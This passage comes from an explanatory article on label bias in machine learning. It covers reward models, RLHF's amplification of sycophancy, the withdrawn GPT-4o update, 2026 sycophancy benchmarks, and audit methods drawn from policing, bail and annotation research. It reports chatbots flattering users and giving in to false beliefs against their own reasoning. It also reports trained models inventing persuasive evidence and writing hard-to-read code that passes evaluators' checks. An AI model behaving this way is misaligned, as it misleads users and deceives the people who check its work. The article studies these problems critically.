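
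The original Llama and Gemma models already showed this difference before any reward modeling, giving different probabilities to the two groups of words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed during training. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. In runs with different amounts of data, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. A third family, Qwen, still differed from Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. In another developer's reward models, the gap remained large after more than 630,000 pairs, but those models were trained with a method designed to preserve parts of the pretrained model.

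This is strong evidence of inheritance, because the preference data and training were the same and only the starting model changed. It is less clear how much the effect matters for ordinary answers. Few people ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word, and preference data may contain little about such questions. A reward model might keep its inherited values on those questions while matching raters' preferences closely on cooking or code.

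The comparison also cannot reveal biases that the pretrained models share. If they all favor confident prose, for example, swapping one for another would not expose that preference. To detect it, a developer would have to compare the pretrained models' preferences with those of people.

### Do reward models learn raters' habits?

Reward models learn some rater habits, most clearly a preference for lists. People favor lists even when they compare edited versions of the same answer, and reward models favor them about as often as people do.

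Length and bold type are more likely cases of reward models exaggerating a pattern in the ratings. The answers raters prefer tend to be longer and use more bold type, but reward models also reward these features where they add nothing. They favor longer answers even when the extra length is padding or the request calls for a short reply. A modest difference in bold type between preferred and rejected answers in the training data can lead a model to almost always score the bolded one of two otherwise identical answers higher, though the difference in score may be small.

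Other biases probably don't come from rater habits. Reward models favor edited answers with jargon or vagueness, which people tend to reject. The preference for jargon seems to come from a coincidence in the training data, while the source of the preference for vagueness is unknown. The preference for certain models' styles can arise even if every rater judges fairly. The difference between "freedom" and "love" comes from pretraining.

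Fein and colleagues still find sycophancy in strong reward models, but the ones Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers no more often than people did. If raters choose flattery about half the time, a reward model that matches them has still learned to reward it in many cases where a more accurate or balanced answer was available.

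## How training against a reward model enlarges a rater habit

A reward model's biases begin to affect users when developers train a chatbot on its scores. If the model scores agreement or bold type even slightly higher, the chatbot can learn to use them nearly every time. The policing loop needed new records each day to enlarge an imbalance, but one fixed set of ratings is enough to do so in a chatbot.

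### Raising the score without moving too far

Training starts from a language model that can already answer questions, and it repeats four steps over many prompts:

1. The policy writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. The training program subtracts a penalty if the policy is now much more likely to write that answer than the starting model was.
4. The program adjusts the numbers inside the policy so that answers with a high net score become more likely.

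The penalty is there because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything its raters saw. Without it, the policy could drift toward strange answers that happen to score well. Over a whole run, the program looks for the policy with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(policy, start)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(policy's probability / starting probability) over the policy's own answers. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. β sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, so a small β allows a large change.

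The policy that maximizes this quantity has an exact formula:

P(answer) after training = P(answer) at the start × e^(r/β) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and Z is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's answers. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this policy, because nobody can list every possible answer to a prompt.

### From a 60% preference to 98% agreement

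Suppose a user states a belief, and the starting model agrees half the time and corrects the user the other half. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward model then scores agreement ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 points higher than correction.

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.405/β). When β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58. The odds go from 1:1 to 58:1, so about 98% of the trained policy's answers agree. The table also covers the 0.1-point bonus for bold type from the previous section.

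| β | Agreeing answers (raters choose them 60% of the time) | Bold answers (raters choose them 52.5% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 62% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 73% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 88% |

The policy reproduces the raters' split only at β = 1. At β = 0.1, moving from 50% to 98% agreement raises the average reward by about 0.20 and adds a penalty of 0.06. Stopping at 60% would raise the reward by only 0.04. The objective doesn't reward matching the raters' proportions, so correction almost disappears from the policy's answers, even though raters favored it in 40% of their choices.

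The method also works because of this enlargement. If the user in the example is right, raters who recognize this 60% of the time produce a policy that gets it right 98% of the time. Training magnifies whatever most choices favor, whether that is accuracy or a habit.

The example is simplified, and 98% is not an estimate for any real chatbot. It gives every agreeing answer the same score, while real answers also differ in accuracy, clarity and length, and a good correction may outscore a clumsy agreement. It also assumes that training reaches the ideal policy. The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with a false belief only 0.1% of the time, the same training would raise the rate to about 5%.

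Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy, by having the policy write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, an agreeing answer then wins unless all N answers are corrections, so the chosen answer agrees 75% of the time with two answers and 94% with four. The size of the score gap doesn't matter, so a reward model that favored agreement only slightly would have the same effect.

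### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Then

share of agreeing answers after training − share before = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. (They define β as the inverse, so their 10 corresponds to 0.1.) Sycophancy therefore grows exactly when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(r/β). In the example, with correction scored at zero, the covariance is 14.2 and Z is 29.3, which gives the rise of 48 percentage points.

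When training is light (β is large), the condition becomes simpler. Agreement grows if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these two averages the mean reward gap.

Stronger training can reduce agreement instead of increasing it, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few highest-scoring answers. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are outstanding, score 5. Agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.25, and training with β = 5 raises agreement from 50% to 53%. Under stronger training with β = 1, the outstanding corrections dominate and agreement falls to about 25%.

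Shapira and colleagues then asked which rater choices produce a mean reward gap. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer matter. The gap depends on the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, averaged over these pairs. For a pair where that chance is 60%, the log-odds are ln(0.6/0.4). If the choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds are positive. If they fit imperfectly, the gap is certain to be positive only when the average exceeds a margin that grows with the reward model's error. The margin is 0.22 when the average error is two percentage points and no choice is more lopsided than 90 to 10.

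Training does not always increase agreement, even when raters choose it in most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% give dangerous advice and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595, or about −0.09. Very light training would therefore reduce agreement slightly. At β = 0.1, however, the policy stops giving the dangerous answers and agrees about 98% of the time. A developer who checked only the average rewards could wrongly conclude that training would not increase agreement.

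The bias favors whatever the user believes, so a dataset with users on both sides of an issue doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

### A penalty for agreement

They also propose a correction that changes the reward as little as possible. For prompts that contain a false belief, the developer trains on

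r − λ × A

where λ is β × ln(average e^(r/β) among agreeing answers / average among correcting answers), or zero if that is negative. In the 60% example λ comes to 0.405, the whole of the reward gap, and the policy stays at 50% agreement.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, the policy trained with the penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing answers to a prompt equally, so it doesn't change their odds relative to one another. The policy can still learn to be clearer or more polite.

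The guarantee is modest, since a starting model that endorses half of users' false beliefs will still endorse half of them. A separate λ for every prompt is impractical, and a single λ for all of them holds sycophancy down only on average. The hardest part is determining A, because the developer needs to know that the user is wrong and detect whether an answer agrees. Agreement is hard to detect when it shows only in what the answer emphasizes. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit them. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy.

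### How often public reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive gap is, using factual questions where the user either added a mistaken guess or challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128 answers.

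Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, which is a lot for questions with a known answer. But corrections scored higher on most prompts, and light training should reduce sycophancy on those. The instructions may have affected tone as well as content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so part of the gap may come from a preference for encouraging prose.

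They then had a different model write N answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on the others. Some of this follows from the mathematics, since the same reward model measured the gap and scored the answers. The useful finding is that a gap measured on one model's answers predicted how sycophancy changed in another's. A public model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before, although that comparison can't isolate agreement from everything else that changed.

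### From obvious cheating to persuasive errors

AI systems sometimes raise a score without doing what the score stands for, which is called reward hacking. When a learned reward stops tracking quality under heavy training, the problem is also called reward overoptimization. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) list several cases in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets. In 2017, a summarizer trained on an automatic score for summaries wrote barely readable text. In 2023, a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange upvotes gave longer and worse answers.

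Wen and colleagues tested whether training could make a model better at fooling the people who check its work. Each model either argued for its answer to a two-choice question about a long passage or wrote a program to solve a programming problem. Evaluators had three minutes per question, or ten per program, to judge whether the output was correct.

The researchers trained on three rewards. One came from a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes, and another from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments. There was too little human data for programming, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks evaluators usually ran.

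| Reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the result. On the questions, however, the evaluators did little better than guessing even before the training.

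Another run suggests that the reward was the cause. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models became more accurate, approval rose only slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less. On the passages, evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, because that reward did not favor good explanations.

### A serious objection

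In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the passage questions never saw the passage, so they could judge only how an argument sounded. The policy saw only the beginning of the passage, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer, so it could hardly learn to be right. When they repeated the training, the policy chose the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

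They then reran the setting with the Arena reward. This time they used a newer model that could read the full passages, gave the reward model those passages too, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found a milder problem in the programming task. The setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments), which may have encouraged dense code. Wen and colleagues told them the limits were deliberate, because real evaluators can't read everything either.

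That defense is partly convincing, but it narrows the conclusion. A reward model that doesn't see the passage, like a rater who never catches an error, can reward only surface signs of accuracy. The original study is good evidence that training on such a reward produces persuasion without accuracy, but weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where raters and reward models can check at least some answers.

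*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar combination on a benchmark called Marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. Unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers and true but misleading statements also became more common. These counts don't measure how many people such wording misled.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval can reward a model for misleading people, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

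OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

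An invented example shows how changing the weights can do this. Suppose the main signal scores correction 0.3 points above agreement, the thumbs data score agreement 0.5 points above correction, and the starting model is equally likely to correct or agree. With β at 0.1, training on the main signal alone leads to about 5% agreement. Giving the thumbs data 20% of the weight raises agreement to 20%, and giving them 40% raises it to 55%.

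OpenAI's tests before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But the company judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so the trial measured the same kind of behavior that the new signal rewarded. It could not show that users' approval no longer tracked the quality of the advice. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model based on the users' reactions.

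This update is the clearest real-world sign that approval data can make a chatbot more sycophantic, but it does not measure the effect. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI has not published a version with only the thumbs signal removed. The company later said it would test for sycophancy before releases and could block a launch over a model's behavior. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) notes that the documentation for GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, describes a training reward aimed specifically at sycophancy.

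### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Current chatbots still give in to persistent users. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots against a language model playing a user who is wrong and never concedes. This simulated user challenged each chatbot for up to 25 turns, on 100 questions that assume something false and 100 requests for advice that assume a stereotype. A chatbot "collapsed" if it stated the false belief as a general truth in its own voice.

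| Chatbot | False facts, within 5 turns | False facts, within 25 turns | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Stereotypes, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include 2–8% of questions on which the chatbot never gave the correct answer. Lack of knowledge explains few of the other collapses. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model correctly explained that traffic lights detect the metal in cars, not their weight, but gave in at turn 12. Its written reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, which the reply left out. For the three commercial chatbots whose reasoning the researchers could read, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50–87% of the collapses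 they examined.

Few real users argue for 25 turns, so these rates don't show how often people get a sycophantic answer. They also depend heavily on how the user is simulated. DeepSeek's model collapsed on 50% of false facts within five turns when Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, but on only 20% with a fixed script. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of the verdicts in a sample.

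The study can't show how much of this comes from training on preferences. It included an open model, Olmo 3, before and after such training, but the comparison was uninformative because the earlier version often repeated itself. Anthropic describes sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. Results may also not carry over from one way of using a model to another. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) finds differences between chat apps and developer APIs for the same prompts.

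In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 102 models from 17 companies opening messages from people facing one of 30 decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away. Each model saw every decision twice, once from someone leaning each way. A model that argued for the better option would support and oppose the user equally often on average. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's side. This tendency showed no significant trend from 2024 to September 2026, when the sample ends.

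Their experiment with 1,500 people also suggests that users want only so much agreement. Participants rated a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Training on ratings like these would slightly discourage further flattery, at least for decisions of this kind. People may want more reassurance when they talk about their own lives, which OpenAI said had become a much more common use of ChatGPT by the time of the GPT-4o update.

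## How to tell that a label tracks the overseer

An auditor can check whether a label records the overseer's behavior in three main ways. They can compare the label with another measure of the target property, give similar cases to different overseers, or change one surface feature of a case while keeping its quality the same.

| Test | What it requires | Evidence that the label tracks the overseer | What it misses |
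|---|---|---|---|
| Another measure of the target | A measure that doesn't depend on the same overseer | Cases with the same true state get different labels | Errors that both measures share |
| Different overseers | Random assignment, or several overseers for each case | Labels depend on who made them | Habits that all the overseers share |
| One feature varied | Pairs of equal quality | Overseers favor one version | Features that nobody thought to vary |

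### Speeding drivers whom police did not stop

Speeding suits the first kind of test because sensors can record drivers whom police never stop. In *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data*, Cai, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) compared speed and location records from about 25 million trips in ten American cities with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding. For each police beat, the small area a patrol covers, they calculated the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h (about 9 mph) over the limit. That share had almost no relation to the beat's proportion of non-White residents (correlation 0.04).

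The stops followed a different pattern. In Mesa, Arizona, a beat where 75% of residents are non-White had about three times as many stops as a beat where 25% are, after adjusting for the amount of driving and speeding. In Houston, the beat with more non-White residents had about 45% fewer stops, although that difference disappeared when the researchers used another statistical model. Across the ten cities, such beats averaged about 20% more stops.

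Police responded to speeding, making about 70% more stops in beats where speeding was one standard deviation above the city's average. A model trained on stops would therefore learn about both driving and patrols. Areas with 10% of a city's residents had between 56% and 76% of its speeding stops, so a department's choice of a few places can unintentionally skew the record in either direction.

The trip data did not include drivers' race, so Cai and colleagues could compare only neighborhoods. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) compared individuals, using location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than white drivers going at the same speed. The researchers found no evidence that accidents or repeat offenses explained this, and they suspect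 animus. An auditor doesn't need to establish the motive, since the same speed led to different labels.

A second measure used to check a label can also depend on an overseer's choices. In Chicago, speed-camera tickets matched the racial make-up of road users better than police stops did, according to *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024). But someone chose where to install the cameras, even though no one picks which passing cars they check.

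### Estimating unrecorded crime in Harris County

Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) used surveys in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* because no sensor records drug use or burglary. They selected 10,000 people from court records in Harris County, Texas, and calculated four published risk scores for each. Black people's scores were only slightly higher than those of White people of the same sex, age group and arrest record.

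They then used two national surveys to estimate how often offenses lead to arrest. In one, people report their own drug use and drunk driving. In the other, victims describe property and violent crimes and whether police made an arrest. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of offenses, so ten arrests at a rate of 5% would imply 200 offenses. The researchers distributed the unrecorded offenses at random within each demographic group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same crime. They then compared people with the same total of recorded and simulated offenses.

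| Risk score | Black–White gap, same arrest record | Black–White gap, same estimated offenses |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each score's range. An auditor with just the arrest file would have seen only the first column and might have concluded that the tools were nearly unbiased. An audit of the health score against cost would also have missed its bias.

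The second column depends on the surveys, since nobody observed the extra offenses. The rates are national, and Harris County's may differ. The gap between Black and White people persisted when Zilka and colleagues varied their assumptions about who committed the unrecorded offenses, but the results for Hispanic people changed a great deal. Police records from 16 states, discussed earlier, show lower arrest rates for Black offenders in robbery and assault, so matching people on violent offenses alone might give a different answer. The study shows convincingly that an audit based on arrests can miss label bias, but its estimate of how much bias is missed is much less certain.

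### Random assignment of cases

When no other measure exists, an auditor can test whether the label depends on who produced it. Suppose a hospital randomly assigns 1,000 chest X-rays to each of two radiologists, and one diagnoses pneumonia in 12% of their X-rays and the other in 6%. Random assignment makes the two sets of patients alike on average. Chance typically produces a difference of about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of six points is strong evidence that the radiologists differ. The gap doesn't show whether one diagnoses pneumonia too often or the other too rarely.

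According to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Chan and Gentzkow studied 4.67 million X-rays from the emergency rooms of American veterans' hospitals. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia most often also missed the most cases. If they had differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed fewer. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* attributes much of the variation in diagnosis to skill. The researchers could discover this only because they had data on missed cases. A developer can't correct for overseers like these just by assuming that some have a lower threshold.

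With data on later outcomes, random assignment can also help to separate overseers' decisions from real differences between groups. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) used it to study bail in New York City. If a judge is randomly assigned defendants and releases nearly all of them, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate among all defendants. The researchers estimated that rate separately for Black and White defendants, then compared how judges treated Black and White defendants of equal average risk. They attributed two-thirds of the gap in release rates to the judges' decisions. If the outcome includes new arrests, though, it still depends partly on the police.

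*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar gap through two stages of child protection, using more than 200,000 maltreatment reports. Black children were 55% more likely to enter foster care than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment at home. Call screeners accounted for up to 19% of this difference, and investigators for the rest. Most of the difference arose in cases with a real danger of further maltreatment. Some of the error may therefore be that white children stayed in dangerous homes, and an auditor who assumed that the lower rate was correct would miss this.

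All this requires that assignment really be random. *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (2018) found systematic deviations in the supposedly random allocation of cases at Brazil's Supreme Court, perhaps because a rule keeps related cases together. An auditor should first check that overseers received similar cases. The choice of overseers also matters. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta's study of six asylum judges, three with very high grant rates and three with very low ones. Choosing judges from the extremes guarantees a large gap. The account also reports suspected bias in how the court allocated cases, so the judges may not have received comparable claims.

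Annotation is easier to test, because several people can label the same text. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared raters who identify as African American or LGBTQ with raters who don't, and their ratings differed in several cases. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) measures how strong and how widespread such differences are without using correct answers, so an auditor can't use its method to determine which group is closer to the truth.

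### Differential item functioning

Exam designers use a more refined version of this comparison. A math question about baseball may be unfair to students who don't know the game, but their lower success rate alone doesn't prove it, because they may also be worse at math. The designers therefore compare students of equal math ability. If the chance of a correct answer still depends on whether a student knows baseball, the question shows differential item functioning.

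The same idea works for raters. An auditor asks whether groups of raters treat equally good answers, or equally hateful comments, differently. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, did this with 50,000 social media comments and 10,000 annotators. Each annotator answered ten questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. The model for the answers is

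log-odds of giving the next higher rating = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for that rating

A severe rater, in this usage, needs more convincing to give a high rating. The model doesn't require raters to agree. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that a severe rater and a lenient one should rate the same comment differently, and that both are useful if each is consistent.

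Sachdeva and colleagues estimated each rater's severity twice, once on comments about Black people and once on comments about white people. When a comment targeted Black people, the odds of giving a higher rating were 1.42 times as large for the typical Black annotator and 0.97 times as large for the typical white annotator. They avoid calling this bias because either group might be noticing something real.

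The formula also shows that this test can't detect a bias shared by every rater. Suppose every rater is too quick to see hatred in comments about one group. Subtracting one point from each rater's true severity on those comments changes the predicted ratings exactly as much as adding one point to the comments' hatefulness, so the model's estimates of hatefulness will include the shared bias.

Exams have the same problem. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give an example with five questions and two equally able groups. Three questions are fair, and the other two favor one group by 0.6 and 0.8 points of log-odds. If the designers mistakenly assume the last question is fair, they will conclude that the favored group is 0.8 points more able and that the three fair questions are biased against it, and this account will fit the data perfectly, just as the correct one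 does.

An anchor is a question that designers trust to be fair. Without one, they can assume that most questions are fair, which gives the right result here because three of the five are. But the answers don't confirm this assumption, and it fails when most raters share the habit or most items trigger it.

Comparing raters with an outside standard can reveal some of the tendencies they share. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine AI models rate comments from the same collection and compared them on a scale fitted to human ratings. In 82 of 126 pairings of a model with a target group, the model's severity differed significantly from its usual level. All nine models more readily rated comments about Muslims as hateful. Because the models shared this tendency, an auditor without the human scale would have had little reason to suspect it. However, the human raters who set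 the standard may have tendencies of their own.

### Testing on new annotators

If a dataset records who labeled each item, an auditor can look for overseer effects without collecting new data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) did this in an influential early paper, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*. They used BERT, now a very old language model, and three datasets in which crowdworkers wrote the questions or sentences and also supplied the answers.

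They first gave the model an identifier for each example's author. If an example's text contained everything relevant, the identifier would add nothing.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the identifier | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% (not significant) |
| MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 82.9% | 84.5% |

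Next they tested the model on annotators whose work was not in its training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random split of the same size for all five sets of new annotators. Results on the other two datasets were mixed.

A drop in accuracy could also mean that the new annotators wrote harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one annotator's examples into the training data and removed the same number of other examples. If the questions were just hard, a few more of them shouldn't help much. Accuracy barely changed in MNLI, but it rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, so in those two datasets the model hadn't learned that annotator's way of writing.

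Because these annotators wrote the texts, the study mostly concerns writing style. Later work applied the approach to people who only choose labels. Annotator embeddings improved predictions on most of the datasets that Deng and colleagues tried, and reward models did worse on unseen pairs from one wave of recruits. If an auditor adds annotator identifiers to ratings, the annotators need to have received similar items. Otherwise the identifier may improve predictions only because it indicates what kind of item the annotator received.

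Testing whether annotators' names help predict their labels takes little effort, and a clear improvement is evidence that the labels depend partly on who gave them. Finding no improvement is only weak evidence against this, because the annotators may share a bias. If they all favor long answers, adding their names won't improve the prediction, and a model that has learned to favor long answers will do just as well on new annotators from the same pool.

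### Two hundred pairs of equal quality

To find a shared habit, an auditor has to vary the item. Suppose the auditor collects 200 pairs of answers, each pair equal in quality but different in length, and raters pick the longer answer in 124, or 62%. If length had no effect, they would pick it about half the time. The standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.035

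The result is 0.12 above one half, or about 3.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a deviation this large in fewer than one in a thousand such tests. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 62% corresponds to a lead of about 0.49 points for the longer answer.

This calculation assumes 200 independent choices. If ten raters each judged 20 pairs, a few people who strongly prefer longer answers could account for much of the result. If choices by the same rater have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.7, and the result is only about two standard errors from chance. It is better to use many raters with a few pairs each, and to randomize which answer comes first.

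Matching the pairs for quality is the hard part. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 48 of the 200 pairs and the two are equal in the rest. Raters with no preference for length, who choose the better answer when there is one and otherwise toss a coin, will on average pick the longer one in 48 + 76 = 124 pairs, which is again 62%.

Asking similar raters to do the matching makes things worse. If they overrate long answers, they will judge two answers equal when the longer one is slightly worse, by just enough to offset the overrating. When they later compare the answers in each pair, they will choose the longer one about half the time and appear to have no preference for length. Exam designers have the same problem when they match students by total score and several of the questions that count toward it are unfair.

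One remedy is to pair two correct answers to a question whose answers can be checked, although the two may still differ in clarity. Another is to edit a single answer, as in the studies of reward models that added jargon or padding. Padding usually makes an answer slightly worse, so if raters still choose the padded version 62% of the time, that rate probably understates their habit of favoring padding. If they choose it half the time, they may still have a habit that offsets the damage.

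An auditor can avoid the matching problem by varying a feature outside the item, such as the position of two answers on the screen. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, the comments stayed the same, so any consistent change in the ratings had to come from the raters. The odds of giving a higher rating fell significantly for the four least capable of the nine models.

### Agreement and held-out accuracy

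Dataset makers often report annotator agreement, and model developers report accuracy on held-out labels, but neither figure shows what the labels measure. Suppose careful raters each pick the better answer 75% of the time and err independently, while other raters always pick the longer answer, which is the better one in half the pairs.

| | Careful raters | Raters who pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
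| Choices that favor the better answer | 75% | 50% |
| Pairs on which two raters agree | 62.5% | 100% |
| Best possible accuracy on held-out choices | 75% | 100% |

The second group's labels contain no information about quality, yet they look better on both of the usual measures, agreement and how well a model can predict the labels. A company that used either measure to choose a vendor or dataset would choose the wrong one.

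Real data show milder versions of this. Black annotators in the hate speech collection agreed with one another about as much as white annotators did, so the agreement figures did not reveal that the two groups' ratings were skewed in different directions. The nine AI models agreed well on how far a comment called for violence (0.758 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but across the five possible answers, a higher rating did not reliably require a more hateful comment.

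High agreement between raters is useful if there is separate evidence that they are judging the target property. Low agreement suggests that individual labels are unreliable, though it may only mean that some raters are stricter than others.

### The order of an audit

An auditor can start with the cheap tests and use them to decide where the expensive ones are worth it.

1. Write down the target property and trace how a case gets its label. This can reveal, for example, that a database stores "nobody checked" as "no".
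2. Look for another measure of the target that already exists, such as laboratory results or a survey. If there is one, compare it with the label among cases of each kind.
3. Repeat and reword some items and change the order of the answers. This exposes unstable labels.
4. Add overseers' identities to the model, and test it on overseers it hasn't seen.
5. Assign a share of new cases at random, or have several groups of overseers label the same ones.
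6. For each habit that seems likely, build pairs of equal quality that differ only in that feature.
7. Pay for a better measurement of the target on a sample of cases.

The sample in the last step must include cases the overseer labeled negative or never examined, since these contain the misses. It may also need to be larger than expected. If 5% of cases are truly positive, a random sample of 400 contains only about 20 positives, and an estimate of the miss rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points. An auditor can reduce this error by sampling more heavily where misses seem likely and weighting the results to compensate.

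An effect in steps 3 to 6 is good evidence that the label depends on something other than the target. The label may still have this problem if no effect appears, because all the overseers may share a habit that nobody thought to test.

Some questions can't be answered without the second or the last step. Suppose longer answers win 62% of ordinary comparisons, every group of raters behaves alike, and nobody can judge quality independently. The raters may favor length, or longer answers may simply be better, and collecting more ratings wouldn't show which. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) describes the same problem formally for exams, where unfair questions and a real difference in ability can't be told apart without further assumptions. A few pairs known to be equal in quality may be enough to choose between the explanations, but someone has to establish that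 they are equal without relying on the same raters' judgment.

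## Ways to correct the label, the model or the training

A developer who finds label bias can change the label, adjust for what the overseer misses, or repair the model trained on the labels. Each remedy needs some information about the target property that the biased labels don't contain.

### Answers that a program can check

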